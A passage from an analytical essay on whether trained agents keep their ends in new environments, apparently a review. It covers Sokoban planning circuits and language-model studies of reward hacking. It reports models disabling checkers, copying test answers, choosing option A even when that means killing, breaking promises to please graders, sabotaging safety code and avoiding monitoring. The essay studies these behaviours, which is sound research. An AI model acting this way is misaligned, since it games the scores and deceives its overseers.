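| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely. The probe vectors did better in every layer, and much better in the third. In examples that Bush and colleagues show, the whole decoded plan changed after the edit and the agent followed the new plan. This is stronger evidence than redirecting the mouse, because the edited signals concern future moves rather than the position of an object.

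Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same type makes its plans. They found channels that each represent a direction of movement. A high activation at a square means a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the plan reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels.

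The plan starts with activations next to the boxes and targets. Certain weights then extend it one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes remain for the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains.

The network also shows that an agent can have a preference without representing the matching quantity internally. In training, every step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and it learned to favor short routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations for a route don't represent its length. The network usually picks the shorter route because that route connects a box with a target sooner. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Saying that the agent "wants to save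 steps" describes its usual behavior well, but the network only follows a process that normally saves steps.

### Does a plan show an end?

Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Their claim is plausible in a limited sense, because the network searches for routes that bring boxes to targets and selects among them, and these routes cause its moves. This is close to Carlsmith's requirement that a representation of an outcome guide the choice of means.

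The network's search has no separate slot for its goal. The weights that start a plan respond to the appearance of boxes and targets, and nothing in the two studies suggests that the network could search equally well for something else. The network is therefore consistent with Belrose and Pope's objection to goal slots.

A plan is good evidence that the agent's moves within a level depend on where they lead, but it doesn't settle whether the end survives a change of environment. Bush and colleagues show the agent planning in levels with more boxes and targets than in training, and in levels where walls appear and disappear. Adapting to a new wall is much like finding another route when a door closes, which the mouse was never tested on. If the new plan still takes a box to a target, the end has survived while the means have changed. However, these are selected examples, without a success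 rate.

Bush and colleagues also found that the network formed plans in levels where the agent was absent. Boxes and targets seem to be enough to trigger planning. Planning can thus be a trained response to cues, although the resulting plan is organized around an outcome. An agent may have an end in one kind of environment and none in others.

Failure in a new environment doesn't show that an agent has lost its end. Taufeeque and colleagues' network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but they got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the weights that extend its plans 1.4 times as strong. This let it keep longer routes stable, which improved its planning without giving it a new objective. Someone who saw only a failed run on such a board could not have told whether the network lacked the end or the ability to plan for it.

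These results may not apply to the mouse, because its network processes each picture once, while the Sokoban network can work on a plan over many rounds. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban agent with a different architecture, but say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

The Sokoban experiments don't involve goal misgeneralization, because the agent had learned to put boxes on targets and the researchers tested it in levels where that was still the right thing to do. The mouse does pursue something its designers didn't reward, but nobody has found a plan inside it. Neither case shows an agent choosing means to a wrong end in a new environment.

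The two designs could be combined. A Sokoban agent could train in levels where every target is on a red floor tile, then be tested in levels where the red tiles and the targets are in different places. If the decoded plan led boxes to the red tiles, and the network planned another route to the same tiles when a wall was added, it would be hard to describe the result as a transferred habit. Even this would show only an end that recurs in each level, because the plan is complete when the last box is in place and gives no evidence that the agent cares about what happens in the next level.

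## Transfer to tasks of a different kind in language models

In the game experiments, researchers moved the cheese, removed the monsters or swapped a line for a gem, but each agent still played the game it had trained on, with the same actions and the same kind of visual input. The agents' behavior therefore can't show whether an end would persist if the task changed.

Language models are better suited to this question because they read and write text whether the task is a poem, a program or a request for advice. They also have many of their abilities before reinforcement learning starts, so they are less likely to fail at a new task for lack of capability. Several groups have trained language models to exploit flawed scoring in some tasks and then tested them in others. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*, another name for specification gaming. Most of these experiments are not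 cases of goal misgeneralization, because the training reward is faulty. But they also test what a model carries over to new environments.

### Three explanations for cheating in a new task

A model that learned to cheat on programming tests and then cheats on other tasks may be repeating a trick out of habit, such as rewriting the file that checks its answer. Or its end may be to get a high score, in which case it would use whatever exploit the new task allows.

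The third explanation does not apply to the mouse. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text how different kinds of people write and behave, so training it to cheat may make it act like a generally dishonest or malicious character, even where cheating gains it nothing.

The *grader* is the process that scores the model's answers. The explanations differ roughly as follows:

| Situation | Familiar trick | High score as the end | General character |
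|---|---|---|---|
| The new task allows only a different exploit | Doesn't cheat | Finds the new exploit | Probably cheats |
| The model learns that the grader rewards honesty | Cheats as before | Stops cheating | Changes little |
| The model believes nothing is being scored | Repeats the trick if the task looks familiar | Has no reason to cheat | Misbehaves anyway |

### Always choosing option A

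Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran the closest language-model counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school math problems into four-option questions and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. The correct answer was always option A, so the reward was right for every question, as it was for every CoinRun level. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

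Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on new questions with shuffled options fell from 82 to 31 percent, while the share on which it chose A rose from 26 to 94 percent. Some larger models kept solving the problems. Others worked out the right number but still chose A. In one example, a model calculated that the difference between two prices was 2 dollars, which was option D, and answered A. The training may have encouraged this mismatch between reasoning and answer, because the models gave only a letter in the first of its three stages and gave the letter before their reasoning in the second.

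The preference for option A also carried over to other subjects. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A on 77 percent of 50 questions about biology, logic and other fields, compared with 27 percent for the controls. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing 84 percent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model had taken on a malicious character, because such a character would have preferred killing in either position.

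This result doesn't quite rule out that the model's end was a high score. A model that aimed for the rewarded answer and believed it was always A would behave the same way. But Mishra and colleagues gave the model 200 more training steps with shuffled options, which should have weakened such a belief, and it still chose killing 70 percent of the time when that was option A, so a habit of choosing A is the simpler explanation.

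### Exploits that take a new form

Choosing A is a single trick that any multiple-choice question allows. Other experiments tested models where the exploit had to be different.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to imitate examples of cheating in harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders with less knowledge. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* also used imitation, and describes its results as "some evidence" that hacking spreads to other contexts. Repeating a familiar trick doesn't easily explain the preference for less knowledgeable graders. However, imitation trains a model to reproduce what a cheating assistant writes, without rewarding the model for cheating. Adopting the general character of such an assistant therefore explains these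 results at least as well as pursuing a high score does.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Their task is a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another that checks the solution, and it can change both. It earns the reward if the check passes, so it can also earn the reward by disabling the check.

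Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* similarly reports that its reinforcement learning runs never produced high rates of hacking. Khalifa and colleagues then had the other six models imitate about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning, and 1.2 percent of those solutions happened to contain cheating. Several of the six then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one ended up cheating on 96 percent of puzzles.

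Three models were tested on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The models could see up to three of the tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a cheat, for example because it contained answers copied from those tests. The share of cheats rose from 4 to 41 percent in one model and from 3 to 38 percent in another. In the third, it was 3 percent after imitation and 17 percent after reinforcement learning.

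The share would also rise if the models simply produced fewer honest solutions. But if the number of cheats had stayed the same, a rise from 4 to 41 percent would require honest solutions to fall to about a seventeenth of their earlier number:

(0.59/0.41) / (0.96/0.04) ≈ 0.06.

It is more likely that cheating itself became more common.

Disabling a check and copying answers are different exploits, so Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit scoring rather than a particular technique. This conclusion is reasonable, but the models sometimes copied answers even before the training. The training may have made them use an exploit they already knew more often, without making them search for new ones.

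Transfer between less similar tasks is harder to explain as the reuse of a trick. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game programming tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and that training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. Flattering a user and gaming a test have little in common as techniques, but both please whoever is judging and both are insincere. The result therefore fits about equally well with a model that has a high score as its end and with one that has a generally insincere character.

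Models can also transfer skill at finding exploits. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), reinforcement learning on historical regulations improved a model's ability to find loopholes in invented ones. The best version beat models trained directly on the invented regulations by more than 15 points. A model whose end was a high score would need this kind of skill, but models without that end can have it too.

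### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A devaluation test could show whether a model stops cheating once it believes that cheating no longer earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, some describing what graders reward and others what users prefer. In these documents, for example, graders might reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences.

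The documents described only preferences and never showed a model acting on them, so the copies couldn't learn the behavior by imitation. The measure was the difference

R(graders want comprehensions, users want loops) − R(graders want loops, users want comprehensions),

where R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. A model that follows the grader has a positive score. The documents had to set the two preferences against each other because, in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too.

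Højmark and colleagues applied this test to two models that Redwood Research had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the test files. The researchers repeated the measurement with the grader set against users, the developer's leadership and European law. The average shift toward the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

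Neither practice at changing test files nor a malicious character would explain why a model adopts a grader's preference about list comprehensions, so its doing so is the best evidence in these experiments that training can make a model pursue a high score by means it didn't practice. The effect in Kimi K2.5 is small, though, and in one of the four kinds of programming task its shift toward the grader's preference was smaller than the original model's, or went the other way.

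They also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could then finish only by breaking the promise. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the developer's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

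| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty seems to have depended on its beliefs about the grader, as one would expect if its end was a high score. A habit of finishing tasks by any means wouldn't disappear when those beliefs changed.

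This evidence comes from a single training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The model also needed little ingenuity, because the documents nearly spelled out what to do. The result shows that the model's behavior is sensitive to what the grader rewards, as Adams and Dickinson's experiment showed that rats' behavior is sensitive to the value of food, but it doesn't show that the model can find a way around an unfamiliar obstacle. As Højmark and colleagues point out, their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that pursues high scores for their own sake from one that pursues them for some further purpose.

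*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model trained on 80 environments that the researchers knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model took long sequences of harmful actions in pursuit of success, including attempts to avoid monitoring. The paper reports no evidence that the model sought reward beyond the current episode. If the model had an end, it was probably one that recurs in each episode, although a failure to find longer-term aims is weak evidence that there were none.

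### Misbehavior where there is no score to gain

Some trained models misbehave in ways that wouldn't obviously raise any score. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning in programming environments from Anthropic's own training. Khalifa and colleagues report that models that learned to cheat there later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that rewarding wrong answers in narrow subjects during reinforcement learning also led to misbehavior in many other subjects.

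The idea that the models learned a general character explains these results better than the idea that they learned to seek a high score. MacDiarmid and colleagues found further support for this when they told models during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, and the wider misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. The instruction changes what cheating implies about the assistant's character without changing which actions earn reward.

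Language models can learn to cheat and carry this over to new programming tasks without developing a broadly malicious character. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on exploitable programming environments. Both models cheated in new environments with a different structure and sought reward more than the untrained models did, but they didn't show the severe misbehavior we would expect from the general-character explanation.

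### Misbehavior that depends on the context

Even a general character may appear only in certain settings. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models trained by imitation on small amounts of harmful material, using some questions that resembled the training examples and some that didn't.

In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none for the same question about a road trip. The harmful answers weren't limited to recipes, so the model was doing more than reproducing the poisoned recipes in its training data.

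In another experiment, the researchers mixed programs containing security flaws with ordinary helpful conversations. When flawed programs made up 20 percent of the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 22.3 percent of the time if it was instructed to format its answer as a piece of Python text. Without that instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent, even when flawed code made up 90 percent of the mixture. Both conditions used the same questions, which were unrelated to programming.

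The triggers can depend on wording more than meaning. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer some personal questions as Hitler would, under an instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when roleplaying. When tested with the same instruction, the model almost always gave its name as Hitler. It also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, though these rates varied a lot between training runs.

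If the model had an end that it pursued everywhere, it wouldn't start pursuing it only when it saw a certain text format or an instruction that shared a few words with one from training. These results look more like a habit, except that the context triggers a whole style of behavior instead of a single action. Inoculation may also work less well than it first seemed, because MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the instruction used in training. When Dubiński and colleagues restored such an instruction, harmful answers returned. The rate was 11.6 percent instead of 21.6 percent when GPT-4.1 had trained on its own answers, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works.

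Transfer by resemblance doesn't require bad examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned acceptable behavior in one context and repeated it in a similarly structured context where it was harmful. Before this training, the models already represented the two kinds of request similarly, so training on one also changed their responses to the other.

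Dubiński and colleagues used imitation in all their experiments, but context also matters after reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models further safety training on conversations. The misbehavior disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tasks where the model acted on its own. The maze agents' attraction to an earlier goal similarly persisted through a second stage of training.

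The same doubt applies to the reward hackers in the grader experiments. Redwood Research trained them on programming and Højmark and colleagues tested them on it, so the familiar context may have activated their sensitivity to graders. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task but not on another. One could repeat their test with poems or medical advice, giving the models documents about what graders of such writing reward. If the reward hackers still followed the grader much more than the original models did, the end would have persisted across a change in the kind of task.
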